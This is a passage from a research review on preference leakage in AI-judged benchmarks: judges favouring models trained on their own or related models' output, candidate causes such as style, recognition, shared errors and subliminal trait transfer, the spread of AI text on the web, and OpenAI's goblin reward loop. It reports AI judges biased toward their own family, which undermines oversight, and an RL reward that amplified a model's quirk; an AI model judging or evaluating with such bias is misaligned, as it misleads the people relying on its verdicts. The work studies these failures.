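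The scores also point to Gemini, since the highest in the study all involve it as a judge and no pair without it averages more than 12%. The size of a judge's bias evidently depends on which other student its own is compared with. If each judge's bias were constant, the first three Mistral averages would imply that Gemini favours its own student by roughly 20 points and that the other two judges have biases of less than 5 points in either direction. But under the same assumption, the pairing with GPT-4o would imply that Claude favours its own student by about 8 points, while the pairing with Gemini would imply a bias of about 10 points against it.

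Li and colleagues also suggest that leakage is greatest between students of similar quality, because the judge's preferences decide close comparisons. This is plausible, even though the formula gives unevenly matched pairs higher scores for the same gap. But they based the conclusion on the first three pairs of generators, which differ in many ways besides how similar their students are in quality.

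### Judges one or more steps removed

Li and colleagues tested weaker kinds of relatedness using only the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, with Mistral students. The first row repeats the result for generators that judge their own students.

| Relation between generator and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Generator learned from the judge, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
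| Generator learned from the judge, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance runs, a Mistral model trained on output from GPT-4o or Gemini answered either the same prompts or an equal number of new ones, and a fresh Mistral student was trained on those answers. The second student's training data contained no text written by the judge, yet the judge's preference for this student was nearly as strong as for one trained directly on the judge's output. On AlpacaEval, the preference was stronger. A developer who trains on the output of an in-house model can therefore still get inflated scores if that model was trained on the judge's output.

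The experiments on model families kept the original student models but changed the judges. In the "same series" test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as judges, and the preference leakage score fell to 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, it fell to 2.8%. Li and colleagues attribute this larger drop to greater differences in architecture and training data.

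However, the older judges were weaker as well as more distantly related. A judge that picks at random in half of all comparisons shows only half of its real preference, so a poor judge can have a low leakage score despite a strong preference. Separating the effects of ability and distance would require equally able judges from the same and different series. The result does show that leakage can be small within a model family, but not that an older model from the same family is a good judge.

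### How the student learns from the generator

The 23.6% average comes from supervised fine-tuning on the generator's answers. Li and colleagues compared this with two other ways of using a generator, again with the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

For direct preference optimisation (DPO), Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral on human-written datasets. They then took two answers to each prompt, had the generator choose the better one, and trained Mistral on the choices. The preference leakage score was 5.2%. They suggest that DPO's focus on preferences limits the unintended transfer of the judge's biases. A simpler explanation is that the student learned only from the generator's choices and had none of its text to imitate.

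The DPO runs covered only one round of training. A judge's bias can compound over repeated selection, so the effect may exceed 5.2% when developers train for more than one round.

The last method put four of the generator's answers in the student's prompt as examples and left the student's parameters unchanged. The score was −2.7%, about as far from zero as some scores for pairs without leakage. Four examples are apparently too few to give the student a style that the judge rewards.

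Developers often mix data from several sources, so Li and colleagues also tested mixtures. In each set of 30,000 examples, 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% came from the generator, and the rest were human-written answers or the output of other models. The score rose with the generator's share, and they found no clear threshold below which leakage disappeared.

Small shares are less harmful than large ones, even though there is no safe threshold. Li and colleagues describe leakage as directly proportional to the share. If that were exactly true, a 10% share would give a score of about 2.4%, which is less than the change from rewording a judge's instructions in some of their tests. Leakage of that size would matter on a leaderboard where models are a point or two apart, but would make little difference when comparing clearly unequal models.

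### Kinds of question and sizes of student

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the benchmark questions by subject. Leakage was lowest for mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, and higher for writing and programming. They classify programming as subjective because a task can have several acceptable solutions. They also sorted the judges' stated reasons and found less leakage when judges cited completeness than when they cited fairness.

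They end their discussion by saying that leakage is more significant for "objective questions and dimensions", which contradicts these results. This is almost certainly a slip for "subjective", the word they use in the heading and the rest of the passage. The data also make more sense that way, because a judge has less room for taste when one answer is plainly wrong. Programming is a borderline case, because a judge that only reads the code can be swayed by its style, but running the code would settle many of the same comparisons.

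When Li and colleagues tested 13 student models from three families, smaller models generally had higher preference leakage scores. The average score was 26.8% for the Llama 3 student with 1 billion parameters and 23.4% for the one with 8 billion. For Qwen 3, it was 31.8% with 0.6 billion parameters and 25.6% with 14 billion. These results led them to revise their earlier proposal that larger students are better at picking up a generator's hidden preferences. They had based it on Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters scoring higher than Mistral with 7 billion, but those two models differ in more than size.

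The Qwen 2.5 family was less regular. Its score peaked at 35.4% with 3 billion parameters and was 27.9% with 14 billion. Differences of a few points are too small to establish a firm rule about model size, given how much the wording of the prompt affects the score. All 13 student models had average scores above 23%, so a developer cannot avoid leakage by choosing a particular size in this range.

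### Testing the measure

The score replaces the unrelated judge in the definition with the model that generated the rival student's training data. That model may be biased toward the rival student, and it may also be better or worse at judging.

When one student is better than the other, a difference in the judges' accuracy can produce a score without any leakage. Suppose GPT-4o's student deserves to win 70% of comparisons with Gemini's. GPT-4o judges accurately and gives it 70%, while Gemini guesses more often and gives it 60%. Neither judge favours its own student, yet the score is 11%. If Gemini judged accurately and GPT-4o guessed more often, the score would be −11%. When the students are equally good, guessing cannot create a false score, but it does shrink a real one.

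Human verdicts on every comparison would show which judge departed from people's preferences and by how much, but the score uses none. People checked only 100 questions, which is too few to detect small differences.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing two judges on the same student is the right basic design. The study used four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Models from each family judged answers from all four, but no model judged its own answers. The obvious test for bias is whether a judge supports its own family more than the others. By that test, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge had none.

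But Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst, and the supposed bias had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality. Awuni and colleagues then compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other three judges. Yi's won 49.7% with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. Both judges therefore had a bias of 7.6 points. Llama's bias was 3.4 points and Gemma's was 8.4.

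Awuni and colleagues also obtained blind human verdicts on some of the pairs. The family effect was essentially unchanged after they accounted for these verdicts, but the check is rough because the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. They distinguish their result from preference leakage because they trained no student models. It shows that judges can favour a related model's writing even when no student has been trained on it. The effect is close in size to the 8.9% that Li and colleagues found for judges of the same series, though the two measures differ.

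### Judges of 2025 and 2026

All the generators and judges in Li and colleagues' main experiments date from 2024, and better judges might have weaker preferences. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, suggests that family preference had not disappeared a year later. It measures how much more each judge favors a related model's answers than human labels support, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges. This addresses both weaknesses of the preference leakage score, which lacks a human standard and relies on a rival that may be biased.

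By this measure, GPT-5 favoured the answers of GPT-4o mini by 5.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 points and those of the older Claude 3 Opus by 6.3. But models do not always favour others in their family. GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but marked down those of an early GPT-4 by 7. These figures are for answers written by the related models themselves, not by student models trained on their output.

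*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), by contrast, reports no family effect in a test with answers from Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and the Indian model Sarvam-M. The analysis subtracts the human scores for the same answers and the average effect among judges from outside the family. The remaining preferences were all within 0.04 standard deviations of zero, and none was statistically significant.

Relatedness can also distort tests of judges. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks 21 models by how well they judge pairs of conversations written by another model. When the writer changed from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order. The effect is strong but confined to the model that wrote the conversations, so it is closer to self-preference than to leakage through a student.

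Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, extend the concern to models that rank text instead of writing it. They used one judge's scores to train models to pick out the children's stories that best fit a given culture. A judge from another model family provided the scores for the final test and was not used in training or model selection. A ranking model can learn a judge's preferences directly from its scores, so a test scored by the same judge would partly measure how well the model had memorised those preferences.

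DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) ran a near-replication with current judges in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write 4,000 coaching scenarios for dental hygiene students, then fine-tuned two small models, Granite 4.1 and Qwen 3, on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol graded the fine-tuned models' answers on seven criteria, including correctness and safety. Only the Claude judge belongs to the same model family as the generator.

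Both students learned from the same generator, so comparing them could not reveal leakage. DeShong and colleagues instead tested whether Claude's grades rose relative to GPT's as the amount of Claude-generated training data grew. Of the 14 results, one per criterion for each student, three moved clearly in the predicted direction, six moved clearly the other way, and five were inconclusive. On correctness, graded from 0 to 1, the amount by which Claude's grades exceeded GPT's grew from 0.06 to 0.17 for the Qwen student but shrank from 0.20 to 0.15 for the Granite student. No criterion showed the predicted change in both students, and DeShong and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support a bias towards the generator.

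This is weak evidence against leakage. The students may have learned Claude's style from the first 1,000 examples, so that further examples changed little. Claude graded correctness more generously than GPT at every training size, but the experiment doesn't show whether that was leakage or ordinary leniency. The judges also checked correctness against reference answers written by Claude, and GPT-6.1 Sol was an unusually strict grader on several criteria. The experiment needed a third student for comparison, trained on another model's answers to the same scenarios.

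This study and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* had judges grade answers one at a time, whereas Li and colleagues, Awuni and colleagues and *PRIMEAPE* had them choose between two answers. This difference could explain part of the disagreement, because a slight preference can decide a close choice but may not move a grade from one level to the next. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since Awuni and colleagues cite earlier work that found family bias in single grades too.

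## Experiments on why judges favour related models

The leakage experiments show which students a judge favours, but not why. The judge might recognise its students' text, or find the style familiar. The students' answers might be better by a standard that the judge and generator share. The judge might also overlook some of the students' errors because it makes the same ones. Researchers have mostly tested these explanations on self-preference, where a judge favours its own text, and the results may not hold for text by a student.

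### Recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise articles from two news datasets. Each model then compared its own summaries with summaries by the other models and by people, with no names attached. It had to pick the better summary in one test and its own summary in another. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

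Researchers tested whether self-recognition causes self-preference by changing how well models could recognise their own text. Fine-tuning on 500 examples raised the recognition accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The researchers also fine-tuned other versions on unrelated properties of summaries, such as length and the number of vowels. Across all versions, models that recognised their own text better also preferred it more, and the relationship was roughly linear.

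Panickssery and colleagues do not call this proof of a cause, and the experiment's design is one reason for caution. In both tests the model sees two summaries and answers with one of two options, so training it to pick its own summary in one test could change its answers in the other, even if recognition plays no part in ordinary judging. Some of the original verdicts also depended heavily on the order of the summaries. Llama 2 reversed its preference in 89% of cases when the order was swapped, and GPT-4 did so in 25%.

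Judges respond to labels that name an author. In the same study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred summaries falsely labelled as their own on one of the two news datasets, but not clearly on the other. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports a similar effect when identical material was labelled differently. In one set of ratings, labelling the judge as the source raised the average from 4.60 to 5.16 for the judge's own work and from 4.52 to 5.09 for another model's. True authorship made a difference of less than 0.1. Leaderboard judges normally see no names, so this effect could occur there only if a judge can identify the author without a label.

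Li and colleagues tested whether judges can recognise their students' answers. They showed each judge an answer and asked whether a model trained on the judge's synthetic data had written it. Accuracy ranged from 41.0% to 53.2%. When the judges had to pick their student's answer from a pair, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%. Li and colleagues describe these results as close to guessing. That is fair for GPT-4o and Gemini, but Llama's 29.8% is so far below 50% that its choices may reflect a real difference between the answers, which it matched to the wrong model.

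The students' answers did differ in recognisable ways. Li and colleagues trained BERT, a small and much older language model, on 80% of the answers from three students, and it identified the author of 82.4% of the rest, compared with about 33% for guessing. BERT had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, which the judges did not have. Still, the two results together suggest that a judge can favour its student's text without being able to identify its source. The family effect that Awuni and colleagues measured is consistent with this, since none of their judges saw its own answers.

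*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more weight to recognition as a cause of self-preference. Nine open models graded answers against checklists, and their self-preference was much stronger for answers they identified as their own. However, the answers a judge can identify are probably also the most typical of its style, so familiarity with that style could also explain the result.

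### Familiar style

If judges favour related models because of style, removing that style from the students' answers should lower the preference leakage score. Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen 3 8B, rewrite the answers before judging, keeping the meaning but neutralising either the style, the format or the wording. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge because the older model was no longer available. The table gives the score for each pair of judges.

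| Feature removed | GPT and Gemini | GPT and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| Style | 9.0% | 3.3% | 14.6% |
| Format | 9.8% | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Wording | 11.2% | 2.4% | 18.2% |

Removing style nearly halved the leakage score for GPT and Gemini. It barely changed the score for GPT and Llama, a pair that had almost no leakage to begin with. For Llama and Gemini, more than three quarters of the leakage remained regardless of which feature the rewriter removed.

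The three reductions for GPT and Gemini are 8.5, 7.7 and 6.3 points, which add up to more than the original 17.5, so they can't be separate contributions. The features may overlap, or any rewriting may lower the score by moving both students' answers towards Qwen's way of writing. A rewrite that left all three features intact would have measured the effect of rewriting itself. Li and colleagues also conclude that GPT judges respond mostly to style and Llama judges to formatting, but each score combines two judges, so the table can't show which judge's verdicts changed.

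Despite these gaps, this experiment provides the most direct evidence about the cause of leakage, because it changes the students' finished answers but not the judges' task. The result also fits the much lower leakage under direct preference optimisation, where students had no generator text to imitate.

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, and it can serve as a measure of familiarity because a model predicts text like its own easily. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) used 33,000 dialogues from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most of these models, whether they had written an answer themselves made little difference at a given perplexity. This explanation also fits leakage, since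 a student trained on the judge's output should write text that the judge can predict easily.

Wataoka and colleagues measured self-preference in eight judges and found it strongest in GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the comparisons where they preferred its own answer, but in only 42.5% of those where they preferred the other model's. Bias may not account for the whole 52-point gap. People preferred GPT-4's answer in about 88% of the comparisons, and the remaining 12% probably include many close calls in which even a fair judge would often disagree with them. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain GPT-4's perplexity values, so they couldn't test their explanation on it.

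Later work suggests that predictability is only part of the cause. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's preference, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge favoured English even when the difference in perplexity was the same. In the study of checklist grading, among the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable, judges still clearly favoured their own on programming tasks, but hardly at all on health questions.

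These experiments did not measure the judge's perplexity on its students' answers. Researchers could compute it for Llama 3.3, whose parameters are public, but Llama showed the least leakage of Li and colleagues' three original judges.

### Answers that really are better

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right to do so. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates deserved from undeserved preference using tasks with checkable results: 500 mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions about facts, and programming exercises with automatic tests. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. When exactly one of the two answers is correct, a preference is deserved only if it is for that answer, regardless of style.

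On the mathematics problems, 96.6% of the choices that Qwen 2.5 72B made in its own favour were deserved. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it chose its own 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons where only one answer is right, the model is right in 960 and picks its own answer in all of them, as well as in 34 of the other 40. Then 960 of its 994 choices for itself are deserved, or 96.6%. Larger and more accurate models generally had a higher share of deserved choices, but they also chose their own answer more often when it was wrong and the other model's was right.

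A judge's preference for its own answers may have little to do with having written them. A judge that gets a problem wrong may be unable to tell which answer is right, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Over 37,448 comparisons, judges supported the replacements almost as strongly as their own answers, and subtracting this baseline left only 10.4% of the measured self-preference.

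Results varied widely between models. On factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0%, which was 19.3 points more than it gave other models'. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news-summary experiment, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse. GPT-4 supported its own inferior summaries about 20 points less than other models' inferior ones. This undermines one of the main pieces of evidence that recognition causes self-preference, though the result comes from only 163 of GPT-4's summaries.

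Judge uncertainty does not necessarily also account for nine tenths of preference leakage. Some replacement answers may have come from models in the judge's own family, and subtracting the judge's support for those would also subtract any family preference. Uncertainty is also less likely to inflate the leakage score, because guessing lowers that score when the students are equally good.

Differences in quality may still explain some of a judge's preference for related models. Most of the questions in the leakage experiments have no single correct answer, and judges may apply different standards. For example, training a model to write long answers with many caveats may also teach it to rate such answers highly, and its students would then meet its standard. Whether that counts as bias depends on whether people share the standard. In the *PRIMEAPE* benchmark, some judges favoured related models'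 answers by more than human labels supported, so a shared standard can't justify all of the preference.

### Mistakes in common

Models that learned from similar data may make the same mistakes, and a judge can't penalise a mistake it would make itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On the larger leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% from random choice. Agreement on wrong answers on the larger leaderboard was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture, after allowing for other characteristics.

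Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This generally inflated the scores of weaker models, especially relatives of the judge. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the judge is wrong on 200, another model is wrong on 400, and both are wrong on 150. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those 150, the judge accepts 90 wrong answers. It also rejects the other model's 50 correct answers to questions the judge got wrong, so the other model scores 64% instead of its true 60%. Raising the agreement by 14 points, about the combined effect of a shared company and architecture, lifts the score to 66%. Most of the inflation in this example therefore comes from mistakes that unrelated models share too.

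Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, gave judges a more realistic task. Nine judges marked written answers by other models as right or wrong without a key. To measure how similar two models are, Goel and colleagues used

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what one would expect of two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Without this correction, any two accurate models would look alike, because unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions.

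Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its 7-billion-parameter relative as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the relative's accuracy on the multiple-choice version of the questions was 41% and Llama's was 51%. Similar models may share a writing style as well as mistakes, so the correlation doesn't separate the effects of the two.

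Shared mistakes are a less convincing explanation for Li and colleagues' results. A mistake that both judges make affects both sets of verdicts on a student, so it largely cancels out of the leakage score. Only mistakes that one judge shares with its students, but not with the other judge, would add to it. Among the strongest models, such mistakes may be a minority. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 among Gemini judges. Shared mistakes should also produce the most leakage where answers are plainly right or wrong, yet Li and colleagues found the least in mathematics. A student could still pick up particular false beliefs from its generator's 30,000 answers, a possibility Li and colleagues didn't test.

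### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student may also inherit traits through subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a model to love cats, have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and filter out everything except numbers and separators. A student fine-tuned on these lists never sees the instruction, but when asked for its favourite animal, it names the cat more often than it did before fine-tuning.

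The original explanation requires the generator and student to start from the same parameters. Call these θ, and suppose a small change Δ gave the generator its love of cats. For small changes, the generator's outputs on any prompts differ from those of the starting model by JΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each parameter. A student that starts at θ and learns to match those outputs first moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and Δ is

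Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. Learning the generator's numbers therefore pulls the student towards the generator's parameters, including those behind its love of cats. If the student starts from different parameters, this guarantee no longer holds.

Experiments consistently show that traits transfer much more strongly between models with a shared base. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, a student built on the same Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. Skills can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a generator trained to count letters answered 11,000 unrelated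 instructions. Training on those answers improved letter counting by 16.8 percentage points in a student with the same base, but a student with a different base did not improve.

Researchers agree less on whether a shared base is strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with small models. When the generator and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students had a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any control, typically by 35 percentage points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, 14% did, typically by 2.5 points. In Pythia models, random lists that kept only the frequencies of the generator's numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the effect.

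Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It disappeared when they trained all of a student model's parameters instead of a small add-on, and it usually weakened when the opening instructions differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues found the effect when training all parameters, but in a much smaller model.

In Li and colleagues' main experiment, no student shared a base model with its generator, so the shared-base mechanism can't explain the results. Ordinary imitation is enough to explain them, because the generators' style was plainly visible in the training answers. Hidden traits might still have passed from generator to student, since Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose. Such traits would have raised a student's score only if they showed in its answers and the judge rewarded them.

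The inheritance runs are an exception because one Mistral model wrote the training data for another. Leakage was almost as strong as in the main experiment. Subliminal learning may have helped preserve it, although copying the visible style would have had the same result. A developer whose student and generator share a base model can't assume that cleaning the style out of the training data will remove everything the judge favours.

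### Explanations that remain entangled

Explicit recognition and a shared base model are the easiest explanations to discount for the main leakage results, because the judges couldn't identify their students and the students didn't share a base model with their generators. Familiar style has the best support. But rewriting an answer's style also changes how predictable it is to the judge and how well it meets the judge's standards, so the rewriting test can't show which of the three matters.

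A further experiment could vary style and content separately. GPT-4o and Gemini could rewrite each other's answers in their own style, keeping the content, and researchers could train a student on each of the four combinations of style and content. If a judge favoured students with its own style regardless of the content's source, shared mistakes and shared knowledge would be unlikely causes of the preference. Human verdicts on the same answers would show whether people also prefer that style. Comparing answers with equal perplexity under the judge would show whether it still favours the style when both are equally predictable.

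## What the web, released models and leaderboards show

Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the public web, where nobody sets the synthetic fraction the way researchers do in experiments. Finding out how much of that text models wrote requires sampling pages and running a detector on them.

### How much of the web models have written

For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 snapshots of the web dating from January 2021 to July 2026. The snapshots came from Common Crawl, a public archive that developers use as a source of training text. A detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and the researchers counted any page scoring at least 0.2 as showing signs of AI authorship. In July 2026,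 10% of pages showed such signs. Among pages with a publication date after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the figure was 35%.

The second figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code. The Pew Research Center explains in its notes on method that these make up just 10% to 15% of pages and are not a random subset, so the July 2026 sample contains at most about 1,500 of them. Together, the two figures imply that only about a quarter of the July pages appeared after ChatGPT's release, if undated pages resemble dated ones and the detector wrongly flags 1% of older pages. If the true proportion is higher, undated new pages must contain less AI text than dated ones.

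The detector also makes mistakes. It flagged 1.09% of .com pages in early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release. Most of these were probably false alarms, because a commercial detector from the same company flagged very few pages from that period. An error of one percentage point is small compared with the 9.35% of .com pages flagged in 2026, but large compared with the rise for university pages, from 0.57% to 1.03%, or from about 11 flagged pages to 16 in the samples.

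The two detectors agreed on 96% of the 62,370 pages that both checked, but mainly because both labeled most pages human-written. If they flagged equal numbers of pages as model-generated, the published agreement statistics imply that each one labeled human-written more than a third of the pages the other flagged. The upward trend is therefore much more reliable than the label on any single page.

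Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, reported much higher figures using the same detector, plus a second one for pages containing English. They analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages and estimated that about 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimate for English-only pages was 33%. They used labelled texts and pages from before ChatGPT to estimate how often the detectors miss AI text or flag human text as AI, and corrected for both errors.

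For missed pages alone to explain the gap between 10% and 33%, the detector would have to catch fewer than three in ten AI-written pages. The choice of pages probably matters too. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other boilerplate and kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, while Bestvater and colleagues scored the whole body text of each page.

Developers filter what they collect, so none of these figures measures the synthetic fraction of a training set. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites but 11.6% of pages from the most-linked ones, so a developer who favours well-linked sites collects less of it.

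*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. If people still write about 65% of new pages, new crawls are on the safer side of the halfway mark in Turgeman and Tirer's Gaussian loop, where early errors fade faster than sampling error. The analogy is loose because web pages are not draws from a bell curve and human pages edited by a model count as AI text. The human majority is also shrinking. The share of AI pages in the whole crawl has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

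Dolezal and colleagues also found evidence that text on the web becomes less varied in meaning as AI text spreads, but no statistically significant evidence that it becomes less factually accurate or less varied in style.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

Samples of the web measure how much model-generated text models are exposed to, but not how that text affects them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a rare account of a feedback loop from inside a deployed system, describing how an odd habit spread through the company's own models.

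ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins first attracted attention in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem especially alarming at the time.

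Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that most came from Nerdy, a personality users could choose whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so goblin mentions per response were nearly 80 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it.

OpenAI next examined answers that models had written during reinforcement learning, which trains a model to increase its reward. It compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with either word.

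This explained the goblins in Nerdy's answers but not those elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It also searched the supervised fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

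OpenAI concluded that the model's habit of mentioning creatures had reinforced itself. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which happened to mention creatures, so the model mentioned them more often. Some of its answers then became fine-tuning data, which strengthened the habit. Small biases compound in the same way in the mathematical models of selection.

The counts, the higher reward for creature words and the parallel rise in mentions are all measurements. The spread of the habit from Nerdy to other answers is a strong inference, because the reward applied only to Nerdy and mentions rose in parallel with and without its instructions. The role of the fine-tuning data is less certain, because OpenAI did not report how many of the creature examples a model had written or describe testing a model trained without them. GPT-5.5 had also started training before anyone found the cause,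 so it may have learned the habit directly from the same reward.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 fell. Removing a personality's instructions does not change what a model has learned, so OpenAI also dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI therefore told the model in Codex, its coding agent, not to mention them. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that this instruction appeared twice in the published prompt.

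OpenAI does not say whether a language model supplied the reward, so the case is evidence of biased selection but not of preference leakage. No test score fell, and the investigations began with complaints from users and staff, who noticed "goblin" because the word is rare. A reward that favoured a common phrase or a cautious tone could go unnoticed for much longer.

### What rising scores leave out

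Released models have improved quickly on most tests, even as developers have trained them on more synthetic data. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. When Chollet and colleagues introduced it in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, verified a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

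A rise like this is hard to reconcile with collapse, if collapse means steadily growing error, at least on tasks with checkable answers. Synthetic data may still have done harm, since a model can improve for other reasons and might have improved faster with different data. The rise is also weak evidence about the tail of the distribution.

Suppose 1% of a test's questions concern obscure subjects. A new model falls from 60% to 0% on those questions but improves from 80% to 85% on the rest. Its average still rises from about 80% to 84%. The drop on obscure subjects lowers the average by only 0.6 points, which is less than chance alone typically shifts it on a 500-question test.

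A model can also lose variety on questions it still answers correctly. If one model can produce ten valid proofs of a theorem and its successor produces only one of them, both get full marks. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about popular benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. These benchmarks score each answer against a fixed standard, so their results can't show whether answers are becoming more alike.

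### Whether newer models are less varied

Researchers can measure variety directly by sampling many answers to open questions and counting the different ideas in them. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) did this for claims about the world. They gave 200 different prompts about each of 155 topics to 27 models dating from late 2022 to 2025. Another model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a program grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

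They then calculated

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. The result is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. Four equally common claims have a diversity of 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the diversity is only about 1.2.

Wright and colleagues estimated how much of each model's full range of claims their sample covered, and compared models at equal coverage. Sampling the same number of claims from every model would have understated the variety of the more varied ones, because they have more rare claims that a sample misses.

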